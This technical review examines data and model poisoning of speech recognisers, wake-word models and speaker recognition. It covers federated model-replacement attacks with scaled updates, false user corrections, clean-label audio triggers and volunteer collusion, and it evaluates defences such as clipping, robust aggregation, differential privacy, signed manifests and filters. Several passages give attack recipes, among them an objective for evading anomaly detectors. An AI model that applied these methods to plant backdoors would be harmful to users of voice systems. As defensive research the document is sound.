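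An attacker can influence which clips the phone keeps by repeating the wake phrase or staying quiet, but the teacher model still assigns the labels. To make the trained model ignore the wake phrase in a certain kind of noise, the attacker would need recordings that the teacher also mislabels, much as they would need web audio that Whisper mislabels. Unlike someone who uploads videos, the attacker can test each clip on the current model before using it, because the server sends that model to every client.

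User corrections give the attacker more control. If the recogniser writes "covert" and the user changes it to "covid", the phone stores the recording with the new text and trains on the pair. An attacker can say "turn on the lights", change the text to "turn off the lights" and create a mislabelled example without modifying the phone's software.

Ordinary users already mislabel audio by accident. When Zhou and colleagues trained on every clip whose text a user had edited, the recogniser quickly got much worse, just as it would with random mislabelling. They think many users were changing what they wanted to say rather than fixing an error. For example, someone might dictate "see you at six", then decide on seven and edit the text.

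Zhou and colleagues solved this by using only edits that included one of 241 new or topical words, such as "mbappe", which the recogniser was likely to get wrong. Word error rate on sentences with these words fell from 17.5% to 16.1%. The list also blocks most false corrections, including "on" to "off". They suggest a later version could build the list automatically from words that many users correct, but a group of fake users might then get a word onto it.

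The experiment also gives a rough idea of how many corrections it takes to teach a word. Training fixed all the test errors for most words that came up at least 100 times, while rarer words often improved only partly. An attacker might need a similar number of false corrections for a rare name, and more for a common word that honest users keep saying, but nobody has tested either case.

Xiao and colleagues filtered corrections with simple rules, for example by rejecting an edit that changes a word's length too much. That catches a clumsy edit such as "covertcovid", but "off" is only one letter longer than "on". They also gave each correction a weight that depends on the corrected words:

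weight = Σ (1 − accuracy) / frequency

Accuracy is how often the existing recogniser gets the word right, and frequency is how common the word is among users' corrections. The weighting helped reduce the error rate on corrected words from 17.5% to 14.9% with no change in general accuracy, but it also makes an attack on rare words easier. In an invented example, "on" has an accuracy of 98% and a frequency of 1%, which gives it a weight of 2, while a surname with an accuracy of 20% and a frequency of 0.01% has a weight of 8,000. If the other 127 clients in the round had an average weight of 100, a single false correction of the surname would provide 39% of the round's combined update. The paper describes no upper limit on the weight, and in the published algorithm each phone calculates its own, so modified software could report an even larger one.

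### Bad audio or a manipulated update

An attacker who only talks to an unmodified phone is limited by its software. In the 2022 wake-word system, users had to opt in before their phones saved any clips. A phone trained only while it was charging and idle, and it could contribute to each training task at most once every 24 hours. Training took about a week and up to 2,000 rounds of 400 clients each, so one phone could send about seven of up to 800,000 updates.

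Model poisoning requires more skill than data poisoning, since the attacker has to change the training software or imitate it. But it lets them train for as long as they like, use any labels and edit the resulting weights directly. The server can't tell from the weights it receives whether a client trained on speech. The attacker still can't choose when the server selects their phone.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how much difference this makes. They write the averaging step as

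G′ = G + (η / n) × Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

where G is the current shared model, G′ the next one, Lᵢ the model that client i returns and n the total number of clients. The attacker first trains a model X that does its normal job well but also contains a backdoor. Sending X itself achieves little, because the honest updates dilute it. The attacker therefore exaggerates the difference between X and G:

L = G + γ × (X − G), with γ = n / η

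When the server multiplies this difference by η/n, the two factors cancel and leave X − G. Late in training, the honest clients' changes point in different directions and mostly cancel each other out, so the new shared model is approximately X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement.

For a plain average of 100 clients, γ is 100. Suppose one weight in the shared model is 2.0, the attacker wants it to be 3.0, and the other 99 clients' changes add up to roughly zero.

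| What the attacker sends | Change in the average | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| +1, the change they want | +0.01 | 2.01 |
| +100, scaled up | +1.00 | 3.00 |
| +100, which the server cuts to a maximum of 2 | +0.02 | 2.02 |

With the cap, the attacker would need 50 phones in the same round to reach 3.0, or would have to keep sending poisoned updates over many rounds while honest clients' updates counteract them.

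### Eight phones in 80,000

The best-known result for model replacement is about text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues treated about 80,000 Reddit users as clients jointly training a model to predict the next word. The attacker wanted the model to complete certain sentences with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". With model replacement, eight malicious clients were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds.

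The server chose 100 clients per round, so one of those eight would take part about once in the experiment. A single scaled update installed the backdoor almost perfectly, and the backdoor lasted for many rounds.

Data poisoning alone needed far more clients than model replacement did. The paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction but as 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000, in its results section. In a second experiment, which used images, an attacker controlling 1% of clients did as well with model replacement as one controlling 20% did with data poisoning.

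Such a backdoor might fade faster in a speech model. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the weights belonged to individual words, and clients changed only the weights for words in their own text. If few people wrote the trigger sentence, few updates overwrote the backdoor. A speech recogniser's encoder processes every recording, so all clients would keep changing the same weights.

Google saves memory by training only some of the recogniser's layers, which may also help against poisoning because a client can't change layers that the server keeps fixed. Zhou and colleagues trained only the decoder on phones, while Xiao and colleagues trained the decoder and the top layer of the encoder. Fortier and colleagues found that a speech language model did not learn a backdoor when its encoder and connector were clean and frozen, but their model had a different design, so the same may not hold for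 these recognisers.

### An attack on federated speaker recognition

Very few researchers seem to have attacked a federated speech model. In *Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Xu and Zhang (2024) attacked federated models that identify who is speaking. They simulated 3,000 clients and trained on ten per round, one of which was always malicious.

One attack uses a value inside the model as its trigger, rather than a sound. The attacker picks one or more neurons near the model's output and a value they rarely take, such as 0.5. In every third round of local training, the attacker forces those neurons to that value and changes the labels to the target speaker. The model learns to associate the value with the target, whatever the recording contains. If a stranger's voice later happens to produce the same value, the model identifies the stranger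 as the target. A person who only supplies audio couldn't carry out this attack, because it requires manipulating the model's internal values during training.

Xu and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate, but they count only the recordings that activated the backdoor, which made up 0.13% to 0.85% of the total, depending on the model and dataset. Their comparison with other attacks, which succeeded 92% to nearly 100% of the time, is therefore misleading, because those attackers could add their trigger whenever they wanted, while this attacker has to wait for a recording that happens to activate the backdoor.

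Even so, the backdoor would matter for a voice lock. If the same rates held for strangers, between 13 and 85 of every 10,000 would be accepted as the target, while NIST's guidance allows one false match in 10,000. A developer who tested with thousands of impostors might notice that nearly all the false matches were with the same person.

The attacker's share of the clients is less realistic. An average round of ten clients would include one malicious client only if about 300 of the 3,000 were malicious. The clients also can't all have been different people, at least on TIMIT, which has only 630 speakers. The paper doesn't explain how the recordings were divided among the clients, so the test may not reproduce the differences between real users' voices and rooms.

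No similar attack on a federated recogniser or wake-word model appears to be well known. None of the Google and Apple studies in the table above included a malicious client.

### What the server can do

The simplest defence is to cap the size of each update. If u is the list of all the changes a client sends, and ‖u‖ its length (the square root of the sum of their squares), the server replaces it with

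u × min(1, C / ‖u‖)

where C is the cap. In the 2022 wake-word system, C was 0.5 and each round had 400 clients, so one client could move a plain average by at most 0.00125. The best model also gave the federated part only 0.1 of the weight of the server-trained part, or about 9% of the total.

A cap on update size stops an attacker from multiplying an update by 100, but not a group of attackers whose updates stay just below the cap. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack against a cap combined with random noise, with 1,000 clients in a round. When 5% of those clients were malicious, the attack still worked for at least some sentences. For five of the ten backdoors they tried, the poisoned model differed too much from the shared model to fit under the cap.

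Backdoors with rare triggers are easier to fit into a small model update. Changing the trigger phrase from "pasta from Astoria is" to the less common "pasta from Astoria tastes" halved the size of the update needed. In speech, a backdoor triggered by an unusual beep may likewise need a smaller update than one that changes how the model recognizes "on".

Caps also disadvantage users whose speech is new to the model, because their phones may need to send large changes. Pelikan and colleagues show mathematically that clipping distorts training more when updates vary a lot, both between clients and within one client's data. They got better results by dividing the cap among the model's layers. This might also hinder an attacker, who could no longer use the whole allowance on one layer. With 36 layers and an equal division, each layer's limit would be C/6. Pelikan and colleagues designed the per-layer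 caps to improve accuracy and did not test them against poisoning.

Robust averaging replaces the mean with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median. If five clients want to change a weight by −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 100, the mean is about 20 and the median is 0.1. But the median can also discard useful updates from a minority of clients. Suppose 10 of 100 clients have an accent that the model handles badly, and the model needs to raise a certain weight to improve. Those ten send +1 and the other 90 send 0. The mean is 0.1, but the median is 0, so the model never learns from the ten. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, using the median lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

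Krum keeps only one client's update, the one closest to its nearest neighbours. Xu and colleagues found that Krum stopped their backdoor, as did the median and a variant of Krum that averages several of the closest updates. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their backdoor easier to plant. Honest updates were scattered widely, so Krum was likely to select a backdoored model if the attacker kept it very close to the current one.

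The results probably differ because Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed their update to beat Krum, while Xu and colleagues used the same attack against every defence. A defence's success against a fixed attack is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

| Defence | Word-prediction backdoor | Speaker-recognition backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Still worked with 5% of a round's clients | Weakened |
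| Krum | Became easier | Stopped |
| Median | Should resist replacement, but lowers accuracy | Stopped |
| Trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values | Not tested | Weakened |
| Anomaly detection | Evaded | Not tested |

Differential privacy combines a cap with noise. Its purpose is to hide whether any one person took part, but it also limits what that person can do to the model. For user-level privacy, the guarantee is

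P(outcome with the user) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the user) + δ

A smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. Pelikan and colleagues estimate that a recogniser could reach an ε of 7.2 with a rise of 1.3 percentage points in word error rate, if at least several million users were available. That guarantee is weak protection against poisoning. Since e^7.2 is about 1,339, one attacker could in theory make a backdoored model up to 1,339 times as likely. For two attackers, the factor is about 1.8 million. In practice the cap and noise may protect much better than this worst case, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

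More noise would give more protection but less accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, the settings that stopped the backdoor also greatly reduced normal accuracy, and differential privacy affected accuracy more than any other defence that Xu and colleagues tried. In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue against a constant amount of noise and propose varying it during training. The noise also has to come from the server or from software that the attacker can't change. In Granqvist and colleagues' system, phones add some noise, which modified software could leave out, and the server adds more.

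Anomaly detection, which looks for updates that differ from the rest, has the same problem as the median, because an honest client with an unusual voice or a noisy kitchen can look like an attacker. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that native and non-native English speakers could be told apart with 80% to 100% accuracy from the models that their devices sent back. The researchers suspect that accents missing from the original training data produce larger and more distinctive updates. A filter that rejects distinctive updates might therefore exclude the speakers whom the model most needs to learn from.

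Al-Ali and colleagues' results also suggest a partial remedy. After they trained the starting model on 137 recordings covering ten accents, the same method identified none of those accents more than 20% of the time, though accents left out of that training remained easy to recognise. If training the starting model on many accents also makes honest updates more alike, manipulated ones might stand out more. The researchers were studying privacy and did not test this.

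An attacker can also train the malicious model to look normal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this loss:

L = α × L_task + (1 − α) × L_anomaly

The first term rewards accuracy on both normal inputs and the backdoor, and the second penalises whatever the server's detector measures, such as distance from the current model. With this objective, they evaded several plausible detectors. They assumed that the attacker knows which detector the server uses. This is sensible when designing a defence, but a real attacker may not know.

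### When the server can't see the updates

Most of these defences require the server to examine each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Updates can reveal personal characteristics such as accent and age, so secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, pairs of phones agree on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose Alice's update is 3, Bob's is 5, and their phones agree on 40. Alice's phone sends 3 + 40 = 43, and Bob's sends 5 − 40 = −35. The server can add these to get the correct total of 8, but it can't work out either update.

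If Mallory joins with a change of 300, the server receives a total of 308. It might reject the round because the total is too large, but it can't identify who sent the large change. If a backdoor needs only a small change, the total may look normal. The server can test the new model on its own recordings, but that won't reveal a backdoor unless the recordings contain the trigger.

Krum, the median and a server-applied cap on the size of each update don't work with ordinary secure aggregation, because they all require the server to see individual updates. The phone can apply the cap before hiding its update, but an attacker's phone can skip that step. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden update is below a size limit, but they require extra computing and communication and can't show that the phone trained on genuine speech with correct labels.

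Noise can still be added to the total, but without an enforced cap on update size, an attacker can send an update big enough to overwhelm the noise. The privacy guarantee then no longer limits the attacker's influence.

A company could instead let a trusted server see individual updates and promise not to misuse or keep them. The server could then filter updates, but users would have to trust the company with information that secure aggregation would have hidden. Granqvist and colleagues compromised for their speaker model by adding some noise on the phone and the rest on a secure server. When they relied on strong noise from the phones alone, accuracy in simulation fell from 95.6% to 82.1%.

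### How many phones would an attacker need?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) make the strongest case against alarm. They argue that most attack papers assume far more malicious clients than anyone could control in a real system with millions of users. When they assumed more realistic numbers, they found that simple defences such as capping the size of updates made federated learning highly robust, even against stronger attacks they designed themselves.

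Their argument applies best to the attacks they focused on, which try to lower a model's accuracy for everybody. A backdoor can leave general accuracy unchanged, so it may succeed where those attacks fail. Their experiments also didn't use speech.

Real-world attacks seem to be rare or unnoticed. In *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023) knew of no widely reported backdoor attack on a federated system running over wireless networks. This is weak evidence of safety, because a good backdoor doesn't cause visible errors and secure aggregation hides which device sent which update.

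Google's wake-word system had nearly 300,000 phones available each day. If model replacement worked as well there as it did for word prediction without a cap on update size, an attacker would need 0.01% of them, or 30 phones. If the server enforced a cap and the attacker needed 5% of each round, as in the test with clipping and noise, the attacker would need about 15,000. One person could buy 30 second-hand phones, but controlling 15,000 would probably take malware or a way to make the server accept thousands of imitation devices.

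## Can collectors keep poisoned audio out of the training set?

Unlike a federated server, a collector who stores recordings in one place can listen to suspicious clips and delete them before training. These checks stop much crude poisoning, but careful poisoning is harder to keep out, especially when the transcripts are correct and the attacker knows what checks to expect.

### Controlling where the audio comes from

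Some precautions don't examine the sound at all. They limit who can add or change recordings, and when.

| Control | What it stops | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | Replacing, trimming or recaptioning a recording after collection | Audio or captions that were bad when the collector copied them |
| Cryptographic hashes | Putting a different file at a listed address | Files that were bad when the maintainer computed the hash |
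| Signed manifests | Changing files or labels inside the developer's own storage | Poison that arrived before signing, or a dishonest signer |
| Contributor limits | One account flooding the dataset | One person with many accounts |
| Delayed snapshots | A malicious edit timed just before collection | Poison that nobody notices during the delay |

A hash helps only if somebody checks it. Carlini and colleagues examined PubFig and FaceScrub, two old collections of face images that already came with hashes. For each collection, only one of the six most popular download scripts compared the hashes with the files.

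A perceptual hash stays the same after small changes, so using one would avoid rejecting files that a website has merely re-encoded. Carlini and colleagues rejected this for images because an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose perceptual hash still matches. The acoustic fingerprints that identify songs would probably have the same weakness, because they have to tolerate the kind of faint noise that many clean-label attacks add.

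A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the collector computed the hash. If a stranger posts a video with false captions in March and the collector hashes it in April, the unchanged file will pass every later check.

A signed manifest protects labels as well as files. The manifest lists everything in the dataset, and Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposes computing one code for each clip:

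code = SHA-256(clip ID, label, hash of the audio, hash of the features)

Software can use a standard hash function, such as SHA-256, to compute a code for each clip and its label. It then hashes the codes in pairs, and hashes the results in pairs, until a single code, the root, represents the whole dataset. A trusted person signs the root. Before training, the software recomputes the root and stops if it differs from the signed one, as it would if anyone had changed a single label from "on" to "off". Proving that a particular clip belongs to a signed dataset of a billion clips takes only about 30 hashes.

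Dahme's own attack is the kind that signatures can stop. The attacker can edit files inside the developer's pipeline, as an insider or a labelling contractor might. Dahme relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars in a collection of about 9,600 traffic sounds, and a classifier trained on the result mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, because trucks made up less than 3% of the data. The 48 labels were 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the truck recordings used for training. (The figures need some caution. At the highest poisoning rate, the paper counts 192 relabelled trucks, more than the roughly 182 it gives for the whole training set.)

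Signing the correct labels beforehand would have exposed these changes. It wouldn't help against a contractor who supplies false labels from the start, or a stranger whose captions were false before anyone collected them.

The value of limiting each person's contributions depends largely on whether poisoning takes a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount. *Voice Corpus*, a guide for Common Voice volunteers, suggests moving on to other work after recording about 300 clips. If a collector enforced that as a limit, two accounts could still supply the average of 388 altered recordings that the targeted attack by Aghakhani and colleagues needed in its smaller test. An attack that needed 0.17% of Whisper's original training audio would take about 260,000 clips of 16 seconds each, or 867 accounts. Collectors of YouTube audio could similarly limit the hours they take from each channel,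 but one person can open many channels.

Delays help when honest people check the source for tampering. Wikipedia's moderators take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. Carlini and colleagues calculate that collecting the articles in random order over 24 hours would therefore protect 89.5% of them, because an attacker could no longer predict when each article would be collected. Wikipedia could also copy each article, wait a day and then apply any corrections from trusted moderators. Moderators undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Attackers can respond by reposting the edit from new accounts or by choosing a page that few people read.

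According to Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice* page, the project releases its data every three months, so a group of attackers would know roughly when to submit clips. If the project waited a few weeks after accepting the last clip before releasing the data, staff would have time to notice accounts that had appeared at around the same time. A delay helps less with scraped video, because viewers have no reason to report a gadget review with a faint beep in it.

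### Volunteers who check each other's clips

Mozilla Common Voice asks speakers to read each sentence exactly and to avoid too much background noise. Other volunteers then listen to the clips and vote on them. A thread on Mozilla's forum, *How clips validation works?*, describes a "2 out of 3 rule", under which a clip passes or fails once two people agree. One user suggested counting the speaker's own playback as a vote, but thought this would be a bad idea if the clip then needed only one more vote, an arrangement that would have let a speaker and one colluding voter approve any clip the speaker recorded.

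As things stand, a group needs three accounts, one to record and two to approve. Its success depends on whether the two voters can reach the right clips. If the site hands out clips at random and the group casts a share q of all votes, it will outvote honest listeners with probability

3q² − 2q³

With 10% of the votes, the group would get 2.8% of its bad clips approved, and with half the votes it would get half of them approved. A few accounts would achieve little in English, but three friends might cast half the votes in a language with few active volunteers. If voters can find particular clips, perhaps by voting when nobody else is online, the group could approve everything it records. It could also vote down other people's recordings of "turn on the lights", leaving fewer clean examples to counteract its poison.

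*Voice Corpus* requires the two approvals to come from different people, but it describes an account as a convenience for tracking progress. Without accounts, it would be hard to tell whether two approvals came from two people.

Clean-label attackers may not need accomplices. Listeners correctly transcribed 87.1% of Aghakhani and colleagues' poisoned recordings. If each volunteer independently accepted a poisoned clip with that probability, the formula above gives an approval rate of 95.4%. About 18 of the 388 recordings would fail, compared with about 50 if only one person checked each clip. Majority voting lets more poisoned clips through because it overrules the occasional listener who mishears the words, and only that listener might have rejected the clip. Volunteers would probably mishear the same noisy clips, though, so the approval rate might be closer to 87%. A clip with a quiet car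 horn would probably pass as well, since the instructions warn only against too much noise.

One reply in *Feedback about validated sentences*, a forum thread about the texts that volunteers read aloud, explains that the project can look up who voted for a particular sentence. If the same is true of clips, staff who find one bad recording could also find the people who approved it and everything else those people approved.

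### Ordinary quality filters

Volunteers can't listen to hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, so people who collect it from the web use automatic filters. The collectors designed these filters to make models more accurate, and any protection against attackers is a side effect.

For Granary, Koluguri and colleagues ran Whisper twice on each recording, first to identify the language and then to transcribe the speech. They discarded clips in which Whisper detected the wrong language. They also removed transcripts that contained repeated word sequences, phrases that Whisper often invents, implausibly long words, or any character outside an approved set of more than 300. Finally, they removed transcripts with far too many or too few characters for the length of the clip.

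This process kept 643,000 of about 1.06 million hours, or 60.7%. The filters improved the data. An English recogniser trained on 14,000 hours from Granary did slightly better on most tests than one trained on 23,500 hours with looser filtering.

Heavy filtering can also help an attacker. Granary's filtering kept only about 20% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian audio from YODAS, one of its sources, largely because the original language labels were unreliable. If all of an attacker's clips pass while 80% of the unpoisoned clips fail, the poisoning rate rises about fivefold, for example from 0.1% to 0.5%. An attacker can make sure their clips pass by recording clearly in the right language.

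These filters miss most plausible false captions, such as "off" for "on". The repetition rule checks each transcript separately, so 250 clips that each contain the attacker's phrase once would pass. Collectors could also look for phrases that recur across many clips, but ordinary phrases recur too. Granary's list of phrases that Whisper hallucinates includes "Thank you very much", which people also say. These gaps matter mainly to developers who train on uploaders' captions, which Granary's developers do not.

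A more useful check on captions is whether a speech recogniser agrees with them. Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, tried this on 90,000 hours of Japanese speech from the internet:

1. They trained a recogniser on all 72 million clips with their original captions.
2. They used it to transcribe the same clips.
3. They calculated the character error rate between each caption and the new transcript. This works like word error rate but counts characters.
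4. They discarded clips above a chosen error rate and continued training the recogniser on the rest.

A quarter of the clips had an error rate of 2.9% or less, so their captions were almost certainly accurate. More than three million clips, about 4%, had a rate of 100% or higher, so their captions had nothing to do with the speech. Training worked best with an error-rate cut-off between 20% and 40%, and the final recogniser made up to 6.4% fewer errors.

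Stricter cut-offs helped less because they also removed correctly captioned speech that was hard to recognise. In one example, the caption correctly mentioned a lightly grilled sardine, but the recogniser got the fish wrong. This gave an error rate of 11.5%, so a 10% cut-off would have discarded the clip. Speakers with unusual accents would presumably lose more clips.

A cut-off loose enough to keep such clips will also keep deliberate errors that are small but important. The table applies a 30% cut-off to invented English examples, assuming the recogniser transcribes every word correctly.

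| What the speaker says | Caption | Character error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on the lights" | "Unlock the door" | 73% | Discarded |
| "Turn on the lights" | "Turn off the lights" | 11% | Kept |
| A 100-character sentence | The same sentence plus "reboot" | 7% | Kept |
| "Unlock the door", with a beep added | "Unlock the door" | 0% | Kept |

The last clip is clean-label poison, and it gets a perfect score because its caption is correct. Some clean-label poison might score lower. The noise in the attack by Li Xinyuan and colleagues makes a surrogate model misrecognise the command, so a similar recogniser used as a filter might produce a transcript that doesn't match the correct label. But the mismatch could be as small as "on" instead of "off", which a loose cut-off would allow.

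The recogniser that checks the captions may also have learned from the poisoned clips. Matsuura and Mimura expect it not to memorise bad captions because it is trained on so much data. That is reasonable for random errors, but a backdoor pairs the same sound with the same text every time. If 250 clips pair a beep with "unlock the door", the recogniser may learn to transcribe the beep as "unlock the door". Its transcripts would then match the false captions, and the filter would keep the poisoned clips.

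A recogniser trained on different data would avoid this, as long as that data didn't include the same uploads. The developer should then train a new model from scratch on the filtered clips. Matsuura and Mimura instead continued with the model already trained on all the data, which makes sense for accuracy but could leave a backdoor in place.

### Filters designed to find poison

One defence from image research, called spectral signatures, looks for training examples that a model represents in an unusual way. Feng and colleagues describe the method, which Tran and colleagues published in 2018. Applied to speech, it would work like this:

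1. Train a model on the unchecked data.
2. Take all the clips with one label, such as "unlock the door", and record the list of numbers that represents each clip inside the model.
3. Find the direction in which these lists vary most.
4. Score each clip by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the clips with the highest scores and train again.

Suppose 95 of the clips contain the phrase and lie at 0 along that direction. The other five contain a beep and something other than the phrase, and lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so the genuine clips score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25.

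This works only if the poison causes more variation than anything else. If a share p of the clips lies a distance d from the rest, it adds

p(1 − p)d²

to the variance. With 5% poisoned and a distance of 10, that is 4.75. With 0.1% poisoned, it is only 0.1. Differences between voices, rooms and microphones might easily contribute 1, in which case the method would find the poison in the first case but delete people with unusual voices in the second.

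Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, begins the same way but then sorts each label's clips into groups with similar internal representations. If the poisoned clips form their own group, the developer can correct their labels and fine-tune the model instead of retraining it from scratch. But the groups might separate high voices from low ones rather than poisoned clips from clean ones.

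Both methods compare many examples that share a label, which suits a keyword classifier with thousands of clips for each word. A speech recogniser's training set can contain millions of different sentences, most of which occur once, so there is no obvious group to compare. A collector could group the audio by word or sound, but somebody would first have to show that this works.

Some evidence suggests that filtering can work for simple speech tasks. According to Li Xinyuan and colleagues, Thebaud and colleagues (2023) used clustering to defend a spoken-command classifier and found that mislabelled poison was vulnerable to filtering. Other kinds of poison may be harder to remove. In their attack taxonomy for NIST (2025), Vassilev and colleagues report that cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it, and that spectral signatures and activation clustering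 both failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

The taxonomy also cites a theoretical result by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern in the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, if many recordings contain a doorbell followed by "come in", nothing in them shows whether the pattern comes from ordinary life or from an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues could find the poisoned examples by assuming that the backdoor was the strongest pattern in the data, but an attacker may be able to weaken the backdoor enough to break that assumption.

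### A test on spoken commands

Collectors can also look for the faint, computed noise that many clean-label attacks add. Li Xinyuan and colleagues tested two such defences against their own backdoor, in which a car horn makes a model output "deactivate" instead of "activate".

The researchers tested two defences. The first was a filter, a small neural network trained on VoxCeleb2 recordings to tell clean audio from audio altered by eight kinds of evasion attack. It classified 98% of similar recordings correctly. Before training the victim model, the researchers ran the filter on the poisoned spoken commands and deleted every clip it flagged. The second defence was a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the computed noise from each clip instead of deleting the clip.

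| Share of eligible clips poisoned | Attack success rate, no defence | With the filter | With a perfect filter | With the denoiser | Filter's detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 0.775 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 82.1% | 0.678 |
| 20% | 99.7% | 23.7% | 5.0% | 87.3% | 0.662 |

The researchers knew which clips they had altered, so they could simulate a perfect filter that deletes exactly those clips. A model trained without poisoned clips still output "deactivate" for 1.3% of the test clips. Against that baseline, the real filter stopped the attack completely at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. At 20%, nearly a quarter of the attacks still worked.

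The detection scores look too low for such good results. Each score is the probability that the filter rates a random poisoned clip as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Without a defense, the attack succeeded 80.8% of the time with only 1% of the eligible clips poisoned. To stop the attack when 10% were poisoned, the filter therefore probably had to remove at least nine-tenths of the poisoned clips.

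With a score of 0.678, it could do that only by deleting many clean clips as well. If a filter catches a share t of the poison and wrongly deletes a share f of the clean clips, its score must be at least t(1 − f). Setting t to 0.9 gives

0.9 × (1 − f) ≤ 0.678, so f ≥ 0.25

The filter would therefore have deleted at least a quarter of the clean clips, though Li Xinyuan and colleagues don't report how many it deleted. It may instead have missed more of the poison, but the remaining poisoned clips were ineffective because this attack is unreliable at low poisoning rates. Losing a quarter of the data may be acceptable for a large English dataset, but not for a language with only a few hundred hours of recordings.

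The denoiser's results also vary widely with the random seed. When the researchers repeated the test at 10% with ten seeds, the attack succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 82.1% in the table. Without a defence, the average was 93.5%. They don't report similar repeats for the filter, so its 1.1% and 23.7% could also be unusual.

Li Xinyuan and colleagues think the denoiser did worse because it removed the computed noise but left the horn. The attacker had also chosen the clips that were hardest to recognise. Removing the noise doesn't make these clips any clearer, so the model may still rely on the horn to learn the label.

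Both defences might improve if somebody trained them on spoken commands. On the other hand, the attacker in this test didn't know about them. An attacker who did could train a copy of the filter and choose noise that reduces

L = L_surrogate + λ × (filter's suspicion score)

The first term is low when the surrogate misclassifies the clip as "activate", and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Li Xinyuan and colleagues suggest that planning for the defence this way might make the attack more successful, but they didn't try it.

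An attacker could also avoid computed noise by mislabelling clips that contain only normal speech and a horn. This filter would have nothing to detect in those clips, although a check against a second recogniser might catch the false label. If collectors used both filters, an attacker would at least have to get past both.

### What governments ask for

The NIST taxonomy describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against". It suggests, but does not require, access controls, data cleaning, and records that prove where data came from and that nobody has altered it.

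The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with two other American agencies and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises developers to keep data in a signed database that records every change, and to check the signature before each training run. If the check fails, they should stop and audit the whole database. They should also look for anomalies and clean the data before every round of training or fine-tuning. It further recommends asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no data known to be compromised.

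The agencies acknowledge that material crawled from the web has no trusted original to hash and no curator to spot malicious changes. They call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor". They suggest, among other things, trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would work poorly for speech, because most recordings of ordinary people appear in only one place. The agencies advise organisations not to use crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

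Two parts of the agencies' advice are doubtful for backdoors. They recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked on text models however much clean text they used. The agencies also suggest that sudden, dramatic changes in a model's performance indicate an attack, while gradual ones indicate ordinary changes in its inputs, but a backdoor may not cause either kind of change.

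According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against cyber-attacks, including data and model poisoning. The measures must suit the system and its risks, but the article doesn't prescribe any particular filter or test.

This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

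The Act's high-risk biometrics category excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, such as a bank's voice login. A general speech recogniser isn't high-risk in itself either. Article 15 therefore won't cover most training on scraped speech unless somebody builds the resulting model into a high-risk system.

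## Can a model trained on poisoned audio be repaired or guarded in use?

Developers who can't keep all poisoned audio out of their training data can still try to stop a backdoor by checking or cleaning each recording before it reaches the deployed model, or by changing the model itself. Both approaches have worked in some tests, but a defence that stops one kind of trigger often misses another, and few researchers have tested these defences against an attacker who knew about them. Checks that look for a trigger don't work against targeted poisoning, which doesn't use one.

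### Removing sounds that aren't speech

A voice activity detector finds the parts of a recording that contain speech and discards the rest, so a trigger such as a car horn should never reach the recogniser.

Bartolini and colleagues tried removing non-speech audio before it reached Whisper Tiny, which they had trained to write commands after everyday sounds. They used Silero, a free detector that splits audio into chunks (here 32 or 64 milliseconds long) and scores how likely each is to contain speech. They deleted the chunks that scored below a threshold, joined up the rest and passed it to Whisper. They also turned the volume down before scoring and restored it afterwards, because this lowered the scores of other sounds but hardly changed those of speech.

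The test covered all five triggers, each paired with one command at a poisoning rate of 2%. The detector almost eliminated the attacks that used a finger snap or a hydraulic lift, whatever the threshold. The car horn and the forklift's reversing alarm were harder to remove when they came just after speech or when people were talking in the background. In the worst case, a car horn after speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%, averaged over the other settings.

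Bartolini and colleagues suggest that this happens because Silero's score for each chunk also depends on earlier chunks. After a long sentence, a brief horn may still score as speech. An attacker could exploit this without technical skill by sounding a horn just after the victim stops talking.

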